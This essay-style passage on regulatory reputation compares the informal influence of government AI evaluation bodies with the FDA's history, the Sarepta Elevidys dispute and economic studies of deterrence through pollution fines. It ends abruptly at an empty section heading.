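# Regulatory reputation and the informal influence of government AI evaluation bodies

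## Reputation, discretion and informal influence

Regulatory reputation is what audiences believe about a regulator's competence, fairness and readiness to act. Political scientists study it because some regulators influence companies well beyond what they can legally order. Much of the evidence comes from older American agencies that regulate drugs, pollution, workplace safety and aviation. Since 2023, governments have set up bodies that test or supervise the most advanced AI models: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a US testing center (CAISI until autumn 2026, CAISSI since then) and the European Commission's AI Office. The British and American bodies cannot compel companies to do anything, so any effect they have must come from something other than legal powers.

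On June 26, 2026, OpenAI, one of the developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), said it was holding back the full public release of GPT-5.6 because the US government had asked it to. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, the company gave early access only to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities. President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month, but it created only a voluntary framework, under which developers could offer a new model to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. OpenAI complied with the request even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government "picking the customers" and the company warned that this level of oversight should not become a permanent standard.

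When a firm does what officials ask even though it could lawfully refuse, a large part of the reason is doubt about how free it really is to refuse. OpenAI may have had such doubts, so its compliance may not have been fully voluntary. Earlier in June the government had ordered Anthropic, a rival developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models on national-security grounds.

### Formal power and discretion

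Formal power is a body's legal authority to order, forbid, inspect or punish. The order to Anthropic was at least a claim to such power, and the company and the government were still in a legal battle when OpenAI made its announcement. The GPT-5.6 case looks more like informal influence, meaning a change in a firm's behaviour that the regulator had no legal power to order, or did not order. This includes the common case in which a regulator has ample powers but gets its way without using them.

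Discretion is a regulator's freedom to choose whom to inspect, what to punish and how severely. It is why firms' beliefs about their regulator matter so much. If a statute fixed every inspection and penalty in advance, a company could predict its treatment by reading the statute, and the character of the officials would make little difference. When officials have wide discretion, the company has to guess whether they will notice what it does, whether they will care, and whether they will remember it the next time the company needs something from them.

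In the literature on regulatory reputation, an audience is any group whose beliefs matter to a regulator, including firms, legislators, courts, scientists, the press and foreign regulators. These audiences can hold quite different views of the same regulator at the same time.

### Carpenter's account

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, developed these ideas most fully in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Power to the People or to the Professionals*, Melnick (2011) took the book's central question to be how a relatively small agency became so powerful and independent. Carpenter's answer is that the FDA's power rested on its reputation among several audiences.

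Carpenter divides reputation into four dimensions, which Henry Miller, a former FDA official who disliked much of Carpenter's book, lists in *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology). Performative reputation depends on whether the agency gets good results. In *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (Harvard Gazette, 2010), Carpenter gives the example of the general public's belief that the FDA has kept people safe. Technical reputation depends on know-how and methods, and the FDA earned it by staffing its drug reviews with clinical pharmacologists whom specialists in universities and industry respected. Procedural reputation depends on whether the agency follows the procedures that law and science suggest. A commissioner damages it by overruling his own staff against the data, as Carpenter thinks Lester Crawford did over the sale of the morning-after pill without prescription. Moral reputation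 covers compassion towards the people a decision affects and freedom from improper influence. Critics attacked the FDA on this ground during the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, when its caution kept experimental drugs from dying patients. The AIDS case suggests that an agency cannot always improve on every dimension at once, since the careful trial that satisfies scientists may look heartless to patients.

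Reputation, for Carpenter, supports three kinds of power:

- Directive power is the ability to require a company or researcher to do something or stop doing it, for instance to change the warnings on a drug's label.
- Gatekeeping power is the ability to decide whether a product may reach the market. The FDA uses it when it refuses to approve a new drug. Miller points out that few other federal agencies have it, though some do for pesticides and animal vaccines.
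- Conceptual power is the ability to set the terms, tests and categories in which an industry thinks. Drug companies everywhere take for granted the FDA's sequence of three phases of clinical trials.

In Melnick's reading, the FDA built its influence mainly on gatekeeping and conceptual power, and much less on direct orders. Conceptual power seems open to a skilled body without legal powers, since inventing a good test doesn't require a statute. But the FDA acquired its conceptual power while it also held a legal veto over every new drug, and companies have an obvious motive to adopt the vocabulary of an agency that can keep their drugs off the market.

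Carpenter thought that the FDA's reputation and power had both declined by 2010, but Melnick doubts that the reputational approach can explain this, because the book includes little about how the agency's audiences were changing. Miller agreed that the FDA's reputation had declined, but argued in Issues in Science and Technology that its legal powers had meanwhile grown, with new authority to dictate labels and to require further trials after approval. If he is right, reputation and formal power can move in opposite directions, which is a good reason to define them separately.

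A regulator can also have a high reputation without regulating well. *Regulator Status*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that the FDA's reputation rested on scientific prestige, and that few of its admirers asked whether it balanced harm, health and cost well. Concern for reputation can even distort decisions. Carpenter observed that agencies build reputations slowly and can lose them fast, so officials come to fear reputational damage in itself. Miller argued that delay is therefore the safest choice for an official, whether or not it benefits the public. An official who approves a harmful drug faces the press and a congressional inquiry, while one who delays a beneficial drug usually faces nothing, because the patients it would have helped never find out.

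### How reputation changes behaviour

Carpenter's scheme explains what a reputation consists of, but it is less explicit about how beliefs about a regulator lead a company to change its product. This can happen in at least three ways: through fear, through trust, and through other audiences' use of the regulator's findings.

Fear of a sanction is the most familiar source of a regulator's informal influence. A firm expects officials to use their discretion against it and adjusts beforehand, so an observer may never see a sanction. Political scientists call this the law of anticipated reactions. Melnick describes how Merck, a drug company that enjoyed the FDA's confidence and relatively quick approvals, kept that confidence by dropping many of its products early in the application process. Fear of a sanction works even on a firm that thinks the regulator is mistaken. Punishing one firm can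 also change the behaviour of others that the regulator has never contacted. This effect, general deterrence, depends on how likely and how severe a penalty seems.

A firm that trusts the body to be right treats its findings as information. If outside testers get past a model's safeguards, the developer's engineers may close the gap simply because they want it closed. CAISI appealed to this motive in May 2026, when it said that its agreements with developers supported "voluntary product improvements". This kind of influence requires no legal power, but the testers must find things that the company's own staff missed. Unlike fear, trust of this kind could be destroyed by a few confident but wrong findings.

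Buyers, investors, courts and legislators also use what a regulator finds. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars with dummies and publishes the data. That agency also sets binding standards, but carmakers have reason to exceed them if customers compare results. Courts can have a similar effect. Carpenter argues that when Judge Henry Friendly ruled in the FDA's favour, he was deferring partly to the image of the agency implied by earlier rulings, rather than to their exact wording. A company that expects judges to side with an agency has less reason to fight it.

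This last route depends on publication. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, though it continued testing models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Developers could still learn from the results, but customers and researchers could not.

All three routes could have influenced OpenAI. The order against Anthropic gave it something to fear. Altman said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", which suggests some agreement on the merits. OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, and investors might well have disliked a quarrel with Washington, though that is a guess. One episode is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but a longer record might be. A firm motivated by fear should cooperate less once the threat recedes,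 a firm that was persuaded should keep cooperating, and a firm that worries about its customers should respond most to findings that become public.

### The enforcement pyramid and the shadow of hierarchy

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, proposed an enforcement pyramid that describes how a threat can work without anyone carrying it out. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade the firm. If the firm does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. It moves back down when the firm starts to cooperate. Most of the work takes place at the base, where persuasion succeeds because both sides know that the regulator can impose the higher sanctions. Firms know that a regulator with only the top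 sanction would find it too drastic to use for ordinary faults, and a regulator that can only persuade has no stronger step to take if persuasion fails.

An AI evaluation body without legal powers is in the latter position, unless someone else supplies the upper levels. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf popularised a phrase for this arrangement in the 1990s, "in the shadow of hierarchy". Firms cooperate voluntarily because a law could follow if they do not. A rational firm compares the burden of cooperating now with the burden of the law it might face later, and considers how far its cooperation would make that law less likely or less severe. On this account, voluntary cooperation should weaken when legislation looks unlikely, or when it looks certain whatever the firm does.

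Firms may also cooperate to help write the eventual rules. OpenAI described its delay in roughly this way, as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

The shadow of hierarchy complicates measuring an evaluator's reputation. A developer with no particular respect for a testing body could still hand over its models because it is worried about the legislature or the president behind it. The Straits Times attributed the GPT-5.6 request to the US government at large, so OpenAI's compliance is weak evidence of CAISI's own reputation.

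### Legitimacy and capture

Reputation is distinct from legitimacy, which is the belief that a body has the right to decide. An agency that an elected parliament has just created may have plenty of legitimacy but no reputation, because nobody yet knows how well or how firmly it will act. A private laboratory may have an excellent reputation for its tests without any recognised right to tell anyone what to do with the results.

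A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture therefore depends on whose interests the regulator's decisions serve, whatever people believe about them. If audiences suspect capture, the regulator's moral reputation suffers, but the suspicion can be wrong, and a captured agency can keep its good name for some time. *Regulating by Repute*, a review of Carpenter's book in the Michigan Law Review, presents his history as a reply to pessimists who expect industry to capture its regulators. Informed observers disagree even about the FDA. Carpenter took seriously the charge that it had become too lax and too close to industry, while Miller pointed to longer trials, more patients per application and sharply rising development costs as signs that it had become too cautious.

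Friendly relations with industry are weak evidence that companies respect an evaluation body's work. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI discussed with officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power. OpenAI may respect the center's tests, but it could equally prefer a civilian tester to security agencies that might slow down releases, or be comfortable dealing with a body that cannot block anything.

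### What an AI evaluation body does

A government AI evaluation body tests advanced models for abilities that could endanger national security or public safety, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Testing by an outside body before a model's release is called pre-deployment evaluation. The developer gives the testers access to the model, often to a version with weakened safeguards or none, so that they can see what it can do when safeguards don't restrict it. Testing can also continue after release, and the agreements signed by the US center, CAISI, allow for work in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had never seen. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. System cards often mention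 what outside evaluators found, but the developer chooses how much to include.

The FDA decides whether a drug may go on sale, but none of the three AI bodies makes that decision for AI models. AISI, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has no statutory power to demand or delay a model and depends on developers' consent. CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the US Commerce Department and began as the US AI Safety Institute. It also works through voluntary agreements, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes it as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. The AI Office, by contrast, enforces a law, the EU AI Act, against providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a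 model itself, require a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market, and impose fines.

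## The Food and Drug Administration and drug companies

The FDA began in 1906 as a weak agency. Its officials could act against mislabelled or adulterated medicines only after companies had put them on sale. Congress gave the agency power over which new drugs could enter the market in 1938 and strengthened that power in 1962, each time after a drug disaster. The main dispute about Carpenter's thesis is how much of the agency's later influence came from those laws and how much from its reputation.

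### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In 1937 an American company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing it properly, and more than 100 people died. FDA staff went to great lengths to recover the remaining bottles from shops and medicine cabinets, as a former employee of the agency's drug center recounts in the magazine Asterisk. They had to rely on the technicality that the product was mislabelled, because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol when it actually contained a poisonous solvent. The next year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

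Carpenter attributes the law more to the FDA and its allies than to the deaths. The agency had wanted this authority for years, but its bill had stalled. Newspapers had given the deaths limited coverage, and most of the victims were African-American men. According to Melnick, the FDA refocused the story on a photogenic white girl from Oklahoma who had also died, and the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, helped it turn public sympathy into votes for the bill. The recovery of the bottles also gave Congress some reason to think the agency could handle a larger job.

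The second disaster, caused by thalidomide, happened mostly outside the United States. The drug company Merrell applied to sell the sedative, already popular in Europe, in September 1960. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. Under the 1938 act, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey repeatedly returned the application because the evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still holding it up when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. About 20,000 Americans had taken thalidomide in clinical trials, and a small number of children in the US were born with defects, but the drug never went on general sale there.

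The American public heard little about Kelsey until July 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver was then trying to pass a drug reform bill that the FDA had helped to draft, and the bill was in trouble. Staff of his antitrust subcommittee leaked her story to Morton Mintz of The Washington Post, who confirmed it with the FDA and published an article about the agency's "heroine". President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August. In October Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which let the FDA require evidence of effectiveness in addition to safety, and gave it authority over clinical research.

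Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that Kelsey's refusal was the most vivid event in building the FDA's reputation. She deserved the credit, but the publicity was planned, and her superiors had put her in the job and backed her because she was the kind of demanding clinical pharmacologist they wanted. The power over effectiveness that the FDA gained in 1962 was not entirely new. Officials had already been arguing that they could not judge whether a drug was safe without considering its intended use, and that a use counted only if the drug was effective for it. In Melnick's account, the 1962 law largely legitimated a power the agency had already taken. Officials had interpreted their 1938 veto broadly, and the publicity about Kelsey helped them get that interpretation written into law.

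### The phased trial

The 1962 amendments called for "well-controlled investigations" but did little to define the term. The scientists who ran drug review at the FDA took it to mean randomized, double-blind trials, in which patients are randomly assigned to get the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know which they are getting.

They also divided the testing into phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, to learn about safe doses and side effects. In phase 2, they give it to a limited group of patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 trials are larger and are meant to establish whether the benefit is real and what the risks are. To move to the next phase, a company has to satisfy the FDA with its results from the last one.

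This scheme is Carpenter's main example of conceptual power. Much of that power operated through paperwork that nobody outside the industry would have noticed. Melnick points out that the forms scientists filled in to reach the next stage of testing often mattered more than published regulations, and that they seldom went through public comment or court review. Drug companies reorganized around the process and put "regulatory affairs" departments near the center of the business. A company that misjudged what the agency wanted could lose years of work. In 1982 Genentech, then a young biotechnology firm, ran a study without first asking whether the FDA would accept the outcomes it was measuring, and the agency rejected the product.

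The FDA also extended its influence through other institutions. It required universities and hospitals to set up review boards to approve research on human subjects, and about 5,000 of these boards checked individual trials. FDA officials examined only the boards' approvals, never their refusals, so a board that wanted to avoid trouble had a strong reason to be strict. The FDA gained influence over a great deal of medical research despite its small budget because it could disqualify a board, and a whole university could then lose its research funding.

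The randomized trial originated outside the FDA, and parts of the drug industry had begun to use it before 1962. The former FDA employee claims in Asterisk that the agency's demands made a good practice universal. That is plausible, though nobody can say how far the practice would have spread on its own.

Foreign governments had no legal duty to copy any of this, but many did. China began reforming its drug regulation in 2015 to bring it closer to that of the FDA and other leading agencies, and it hired American experts to help. Asterisk cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese drugs now make up 26% of global licensing deals, up from almost none in 2015. Admiration for the FDA's science may explain part of the imitation, but money is also a good reason. Carpenter (2007) pointed out in a draft introduction to *Reputation and Power* that the US was by far the world's largest drug market and the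 only major economy without explicit price controls or national health insurance, so companies everywhere wanted to sell there. Companies can do that more easily if trials in their home country are run to American standards.

### Requests that companies rarely refuse

In 2008 the FDA generally had no legal power to order the recall of a dangerous drug. It asked companies to recall products "voluntarily", and they usually did. *The Little Agency That Could* (Noah, 2008), a law review article, describes this as one of several kinds of "arm-twisting", in which officials threaten a sanction or withhold a benefit to get something they could not require directly.

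Companies agreed to recalls because the alternatives were worse. The agency could go to court to seize the product or stop its sale, and it could warn the public. A legal scholar whom Noah cites judged in 1973 that bad publicity was usually the most powerful of these threats. A company that recalled its own product at least had some control over the announcement. FDA officials were so comfortable with this arrangement that they generally resisted proposals to give them a formal recall power, which they expected Congress to tie to slow procedures.

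Non-binding guidance works in a similar way. When regulations became slower to issue and easier to challenge in court, the FDA began to publish more guidelines instead. It used them, for example, to encourage new methods of quality control in drug factories without amending manufacturing rules that were by then 25 years old. Companies are legally free to ignore a guideline, but few want to explain why they did so to the people reviewing their next drug. Noah objects that such guidelines operate as rules without going through rulemaking procedures. They also leave the agency's officials free to change their minds.

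Companies also agree to studies that no statute requires. For decades the FDA made approval of some drugs conditional on further research after they went on sale, although the law did not mention such studies until 1997. Noah's most striking example is a food additive, the fat substitute olestra, on which Procter & Gamble had spent more than $200 million. The FDA approved it in January 1996, nearly 25 years after the company first contacted the agency and days before the patents expired. The agency warned that it would treat the approval as void if the company did not carry out a set of follow-up studies. Noah argues that the FDA had no authority to cancel an approval that way, but Procter & Gamble was in a poor position to challenge it.

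He attributes much of this compliance to fear of retaliation. In a survey that Forbes reported in 1993, 84% of respondents said they had held back potentially legitimate complaints against the FDA for that reason. Congress held hearings on such accusations two years later, and the senior Democrat John Dingell said that a fuller look at the five cases under discussion made them seem premature. The fear could make companies comply even if it was unfounded, because a company with several drugs awaiting review has little to gain from testing whether officials hold grudges.

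Post-approval studies also show that this influence can weaken once a drug is approved. Companies promised the studies when they needed approval, but the FDA did a poor job of holding them to their promises afterwards. In early 2006, 65% of the promised studies were still pending, according to a Washington Post report that Noah cites. Congress gave the agency broader authority over such studies in 2007. If companies had been acting out of respect for the FDA's scientific judgement, they would probably have finished more of the studies.

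### Elevidys

Sarepta Therapeutics sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The FDA first approved it in 2023, against the recommendations of some of its own scientists, and widened the approval in 2024. Two teenage boys who had taken it died of liver injury in 2025, and in June Sarepta stopped shipping it for patients who could no longer walk. In July the company confirmed a third death, of a 51-year-old patient in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy that used the same kind of virus to deliver genes.

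On Friday, July 18, 2025, FDA leaders asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, and the company refused. The AP called the refusal highly unusual, since companies "almost always comply" with such requests. Sarepta said its own review had found no new safety problem in younger patients who could still walk. It also disliked how the request arrived, saying it had learned of the request from media reports at the same time as the public, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Stands Ground Against HHS Request To Stop Elevidys Shipments*. Sarepta wrote in a July 19 letter that the FDA did make an informal request later on the afternoon of July 18.

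The FDA announced the refusal in a press release the same evening, along with several measures that did not need the company's consent. It halted Sarepta's trials of gene therapies for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. It revoked the "platform technology" designation it had granted the month before, which recognised the company's viral delivery system as reusable in other drugs. It also told Sarepta that the approval of Elevidys should cover only patients who could walk, and said it was considering further regulatory action.

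Sarepta gave in on Monday, July 21, 2025. In the company's announcement that day, its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said that keeping a "productive working relationship" with the FDA "required this temporary suspension". He did not say that the agency had changed the company's mind about the drug's safety.

The most obvious threat behind the request was formal withdrawal of the approval, but that can take months or even years. AP's *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure* (2025) adds that in the rare cases when companies had resisted, the FDA eventually prevailed after public hearings and appeals. A company that resisted could therefore expect to lose, but it could keep earning money from the drug in the meantime. The quicker threats were to everything else Sarepta needed from the agency. It had trials that the FDA had just stopped, a change to the Elevidys label under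 review, and three other Duchenne drugs on the market whose benefits it had not yet confirmed. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen told investors that defiance would have "irreparably damaged" the relationship "under the current leadership and administration". Neither side's announcement mentioned a private threat to the other drugs, but Sarepta could see the danger without one.

Investors may have added to the pressure. Sarepta's shares fell more than 35% on the Friday, but the market closed before the company announced its refusal, so the fall mainly reflects the deaths and the prospect of lost sales. The shares kept falling on Tuesday, after the company had agreed to the pause.

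The same analyst expected the pause to last three to six months. On July 28, six days after the pause took effect, the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk (AJMC, *FDA Recommends Sarepta Resume DMD Gene Therapy Shipments for Ambulatory Patients*, 2025). In November the agency narrowed the approval to those patients and required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about liver injury. Elevidys still brought in $102 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Sarepta, first-quarter results, 2026). But by July 2026 sales were declining and competitors were approaching, and the company replaced Ingram (Fidler, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*, 2026).

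Sarepta complied mostly out of fear, one of the routes to influence described earlier. It disputed the FDA's judgement in public, then three days later did what the agency had asked. The request was informal, but the FDA had formal powers over nearly every part of the company's business.

### Visible and invisible mistakes

Reputation also limits what the FDA can do. Miller, who spent about 15 years at the agency, pointed out that harmful approvals cause scandals while harmful delays usually go unnoticed. He thinks this led the FDA to delay or reject products as different as vaccines, painkillers, artificial joints and fat substitutes. From the 1960s, economists and business leaders made a related complaint about a "drug lag", meaning that new medicines reached Europeans before Americans. This criticism had little effect for a long time because it rested on statistics, and the patients who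 died waiting for a drug did not know they were among those harmed by the delay.

The AIDS epidemic changed this because patients knew they were waiting for drugs. They had a fatal disease and no good treatment, so they demanded access to experimental drugs, and in October 1988 activists besieged the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Carpenter thinks that attacks on the agency's moral reputation by cancer and AIDS patients changed its behaviour far more than the drug-lag argument had. The FDA widened "compassionate use", which gives patients without alternatives access to unapproved drugs. In 1992 it created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on weaker evidence, such as an effect on a blood test or tumour size, while it runs further trials to see whether patients benefit.

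Many histories present these reforms as a victory for the activists, but Carpenter thinks the FDA made concessions skilfully and kept its power. The terms of accelerated approval lend his view some support. Noah notes that companies using it had to accept limits on distribution, submit their advertising in advance, and give up their legal right to a hearing if the FDA later withdrew the drug. When companies objected that the statute authorised none of these conditions, the agency replied that they were free to seek approval in the ordinary way.

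Officials are therefore most cautious when no identifiable group of patients is waiting for the drug. When patients have organised to demand it, officials can face as much blame for refusing as for approving. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, the head of drug review, overruled her staff to approve Exondys, another of Sarepta's Duchenne drugs, despite limited evidence that it worked.

In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers considered two large trials of Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The trials had conflicting results, and none of the advisers voted that the positive one was adequate evidence of a benefit. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway, through accelerated approval, because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Three of the advisers resigned. Several large hospitals declined to give the drug,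 and in 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned it in 2024. The FDA had used its gatekeeping power lawfully, but these hospitals and Medicare did not treat its approval as sufficient reason to use or pay for the drug. The initial price of $56,000 a year also gave them a reason to examine the evidence closely.

Concern for reputation can also push the agency the other way once a drug is on the market, because withdrawing the drug means admitting that approving it may have been a mistake. Melnick writes that the FDA's clinical pharmacologists, who had staked their reputations on a drug, tended to discount warnings from the epidemiologists who tracked its effects in ordinary use. One epidemiologist complained that reviewers came to see an approved drug as their "own child". This happened with Vioxx, a painkiller made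 by Merck, the company the agency trusted most. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after evidence that it caused heart attacks and strokes had been building up for years. The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006.

### The agency's standing since 2025

By the time of the Elevidys dispute, the FDA had lost an estimated 15% of its staff to cuts, and many of its experienced leaders were gone. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had publicly said he distrusted the agency, ran the department that oversees it. According to Asterisk, the FDA's political appointees were overruling career staff, and even drug companies were worried. They had reason to worry, because a company planning a ten-year development program needs to know what evidence the agency will accept at the end.

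People disagree about why the agency's reputation fell. A New York Times article blames years of the FDA's own mistakes. The former employee writing in Asterisk blames a general collapse of trust in experts, and argues that the agency had been improving by most practical measures. Its staff more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, it became the fastest drug reviewer in the world, and it helped companies develop Covid vaccines in record time. Its reputation fell most sharply straight afterwards, as opinion about the vaccines split along party lines. If this account is right, good results don't protect a regulator whose work becomes a partisan issue.

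By mid-2026 the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the head of biological products, Vinay Prasad, had both left. BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs* reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected the agency to become more lenient on rare diseases and already saw some "softening". The FDA had agreed to consider uniQure's Huntington's disease therapy on evidence it had earlier called insufficient, and had accepted a new application for a melanoma treatment it had rejected twice. It had also agreed to review two of Sarepta's older Duchenne drugs for full approval, although the drugs had not significantly improved movement in the trial meant to confirm their benefit.

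Accepting an application does not mean approving it, and some of these changes may be scientifically sound. But the analysts were predicting the FDA's decisions from the departure of two officials, with no change in the law. Officials had wide discretion, so part of what companies feared in 2025 was the particular people exercising it. The FDA's technical reputation had always depended instead on the belief that the data would decide, whoever was in charge.

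### Reputation or veto?

The simplest objection to Carpenter is that companies obey the FDA because it can stop them from selling drugs. Most of the evidence about individual companies fits this view. Nearly all of Noah's examples depend on licensing or the threat of seizure, and he says that licensing gives the agency its greatest leverage. Sarepta gave in to the FDA even though the agency's reputation was at a low point.

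Miller's criticism in Issues in Science and Technology supports the same conclusion. If the FDA's power came mainly from its reputation, the two should have declined together, but he thinks the agency grew stronger as its reputation declined. Some of that growth came from new statutes, which Carpenter could set aside as formal power. However, Miller also says that officials had begun, sometimes without legal authority, to demand proof that a new drug was better than existing ones. An agency losing respect should have found it harder to impose such demands, unless companies were responding to its veto over new drugs all along.

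The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Regulator Status* that the FDA's reputation rested on scientific prestige, but even an undeserved reputation can be a source of power. Melnick doubts that reputation can explain the FDA's decline, and this objection is harder to answer. He compares the agency with the Social Security Administration, the FBI and the Forest Service, which also lost standing as the politics around them changed. The comparison suggests that an agency controls its reputation less than Carpenter's account of 1938 and 1962 implies.

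Carpenter's best reply is that the FDA's veto and its reputation cannot be neatly separated. "Power supports the agency's reputation, and reputation feeds the power", he wrote in the 2007 draft. He argued that other agencies license products too, but few if any have the FDA's discretion and authority. The comparison is imperfect, because drugs are worth more than most things that governments license. The FDA's history is better evidence for his view. The agency had to persuade Congress to create the veto and then to extend it, and both times it relied on a public image that it had helped to make. Judges then let the agency interpret its powers broadly. Noah, who disapproves of much that the FDA did with those powers, attributes this to the judges' respect for its expertise.

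A reasonable view is that the veto explains why drug companies do what the FDA asks, while reputation explains much of how the agency won, extended and kept the veto. Reputation also matters with organizations the veto does not bind, such as the hospitals and insurers that refused to follow the FDA on Aduhelm. The agency had no veto over new drugs before 1938, so its position then is the closest in its history to that of the British and American AI testing bodies. Its competence in that period, in tracking down the bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide, helped it win a stronger law, and its great influence over drug companies came afterwards.

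## Pollution fines and workplace-safety press releases

The FDA's history cannot show how much a regulator's reputation alone changes companies' behaviour, because the agency always had a veto as well. Pollution and workplace-safety agencies offer better evidence. They oversee thousands of similar plants, punish some violations and overlook others, and keep records of both. Economists have used those records to measure general deterrence, the effect of punishing one firm on what other firms do.

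### How one fine can change many firms' decisions

Suppose the firms in an industry do not know whether their regulator is tough or lenient, and initially think there is a 30% chance that it is tough. For simplicity, assume the regulator detects every violation. A tough regulator fines 80% of violations, and a lenient one fines 10%. Each fine is $10 million.

A firm that breaks the rule then has a 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% chance of paying the fine, so its expected penalty is $3.1 million. If compliance costs $4 million, breaking the rule is cheaper.

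Suppose the regulator now fines one firm and the others hear about it. A tough regulator is much more likely to do this than a lenient one, so by Bayes' rule the chance that this regulator is tough rises to 0.24 ÷ 0.31, or about 77%. The expected penalty rises to $6.4 million and every firm decides to comply, although the law and the size of the fine have not changed. If the regulator had not fined the firm, the others would have lowered their estimate that it is tough to about 9%, and the expected penalty would have fallen to $1.6 million.

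| What the firms have seen | Chance that the regulator is tough | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | $3.1 million | Violate |
| One violation let pass | 9% | $1.6 million | Violate |
| One fine | 77% | $6.4 million | Comply |
| One fine, then one violation let pass | 43% | $4.03 million | Comply, barely |
| One fine, then two violations let pass | 14% | $2.0 million | Violate |

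With these numbers, a fine loses its effect once firms see two violations go unpunished, so the regulator has to keep enforcing the rules to keep its reputation. Other firms also have to hear about the fine, because a private fine changes beliefs only at the firm that pays it. Real firms have different compliance costs, so a real fine would change only some firms' decisions.

### Fines on paper mills

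Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, looked for this effect among 217 large American pulp and paper mills. They assumed that mills, roughly like the firms in the example, raise their estimate of the expected penalty when they see a neighbour fined and lower it when violations go unpunished.

The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month. State agencies oversaw most of them and regional offices of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversaw the rest, for a total of 23 jurisdictions. Regulators had wide discretion and rarely issued fines. The records for 1988 to 1996 contain 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000. Shimshack and Ward estimated how a mill's chance of a violation changed after its regulator fined any mill in the same state, controlling for inspections,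 the mill's size, economic conditions and lasting differences between mills.

In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% at mills across the state. The fined mill's own reduction was 67%, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the second year, the estimated statewide reduction shrank to about 27%, which was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Without statistical controls, violation rates were 62% lower in the first year after a fine than in other years.

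The average fine was $48,000, a small amount for a large paper mill. A fine 10% larger was associated with a further drop of only about 1% in violations. This fits the idea that mills were reacting mainly to what they learned about the regulator from the fine. Shimshack and Ward add that a fine may also hurt a mill through bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator.

The authorities also issued 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine. Shimshack and Ward could not detect any effect of these on compliance, either at the mills that received them or at others. This is discouraging for an agency that can only write letters, though 44 cases are not many. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005) covers air pollution from 116 paper mills between 1979 and 1990. Mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions, though that category may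 include fines. An average over all mills could therefore hide a response at some of them.

The main weakness of the water-pollution study is that regulators did not choose at random when to impose fines. A state government that had turned against polluters might have fined one mill and pressed the others in ways that the records do not show. Violations might also have peaked just before a fine and would have returned to normal anyway. The timing counts against this second explanation, because the average fine came more than five months after the violation, while unusual runs of violations faded within about three months. Mills might also have reported less honestly once they feared a fine, but Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference between the compliance rates that mills reported with and without an inspector present.

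They did not observe what mill managers believed. The economist Matthew Johnson, whose study comes next, cites a 2005 survey of 233 manufacturing firms by Thornton and colleagues that comes closer. Respondents who could recall more examples of enforcement against other firms were more likely to say they had acted to improve their environmental performance. But as Thornton and colleagues acknowledged, managers who already cared about the environment may have paid more attention to the news.

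### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

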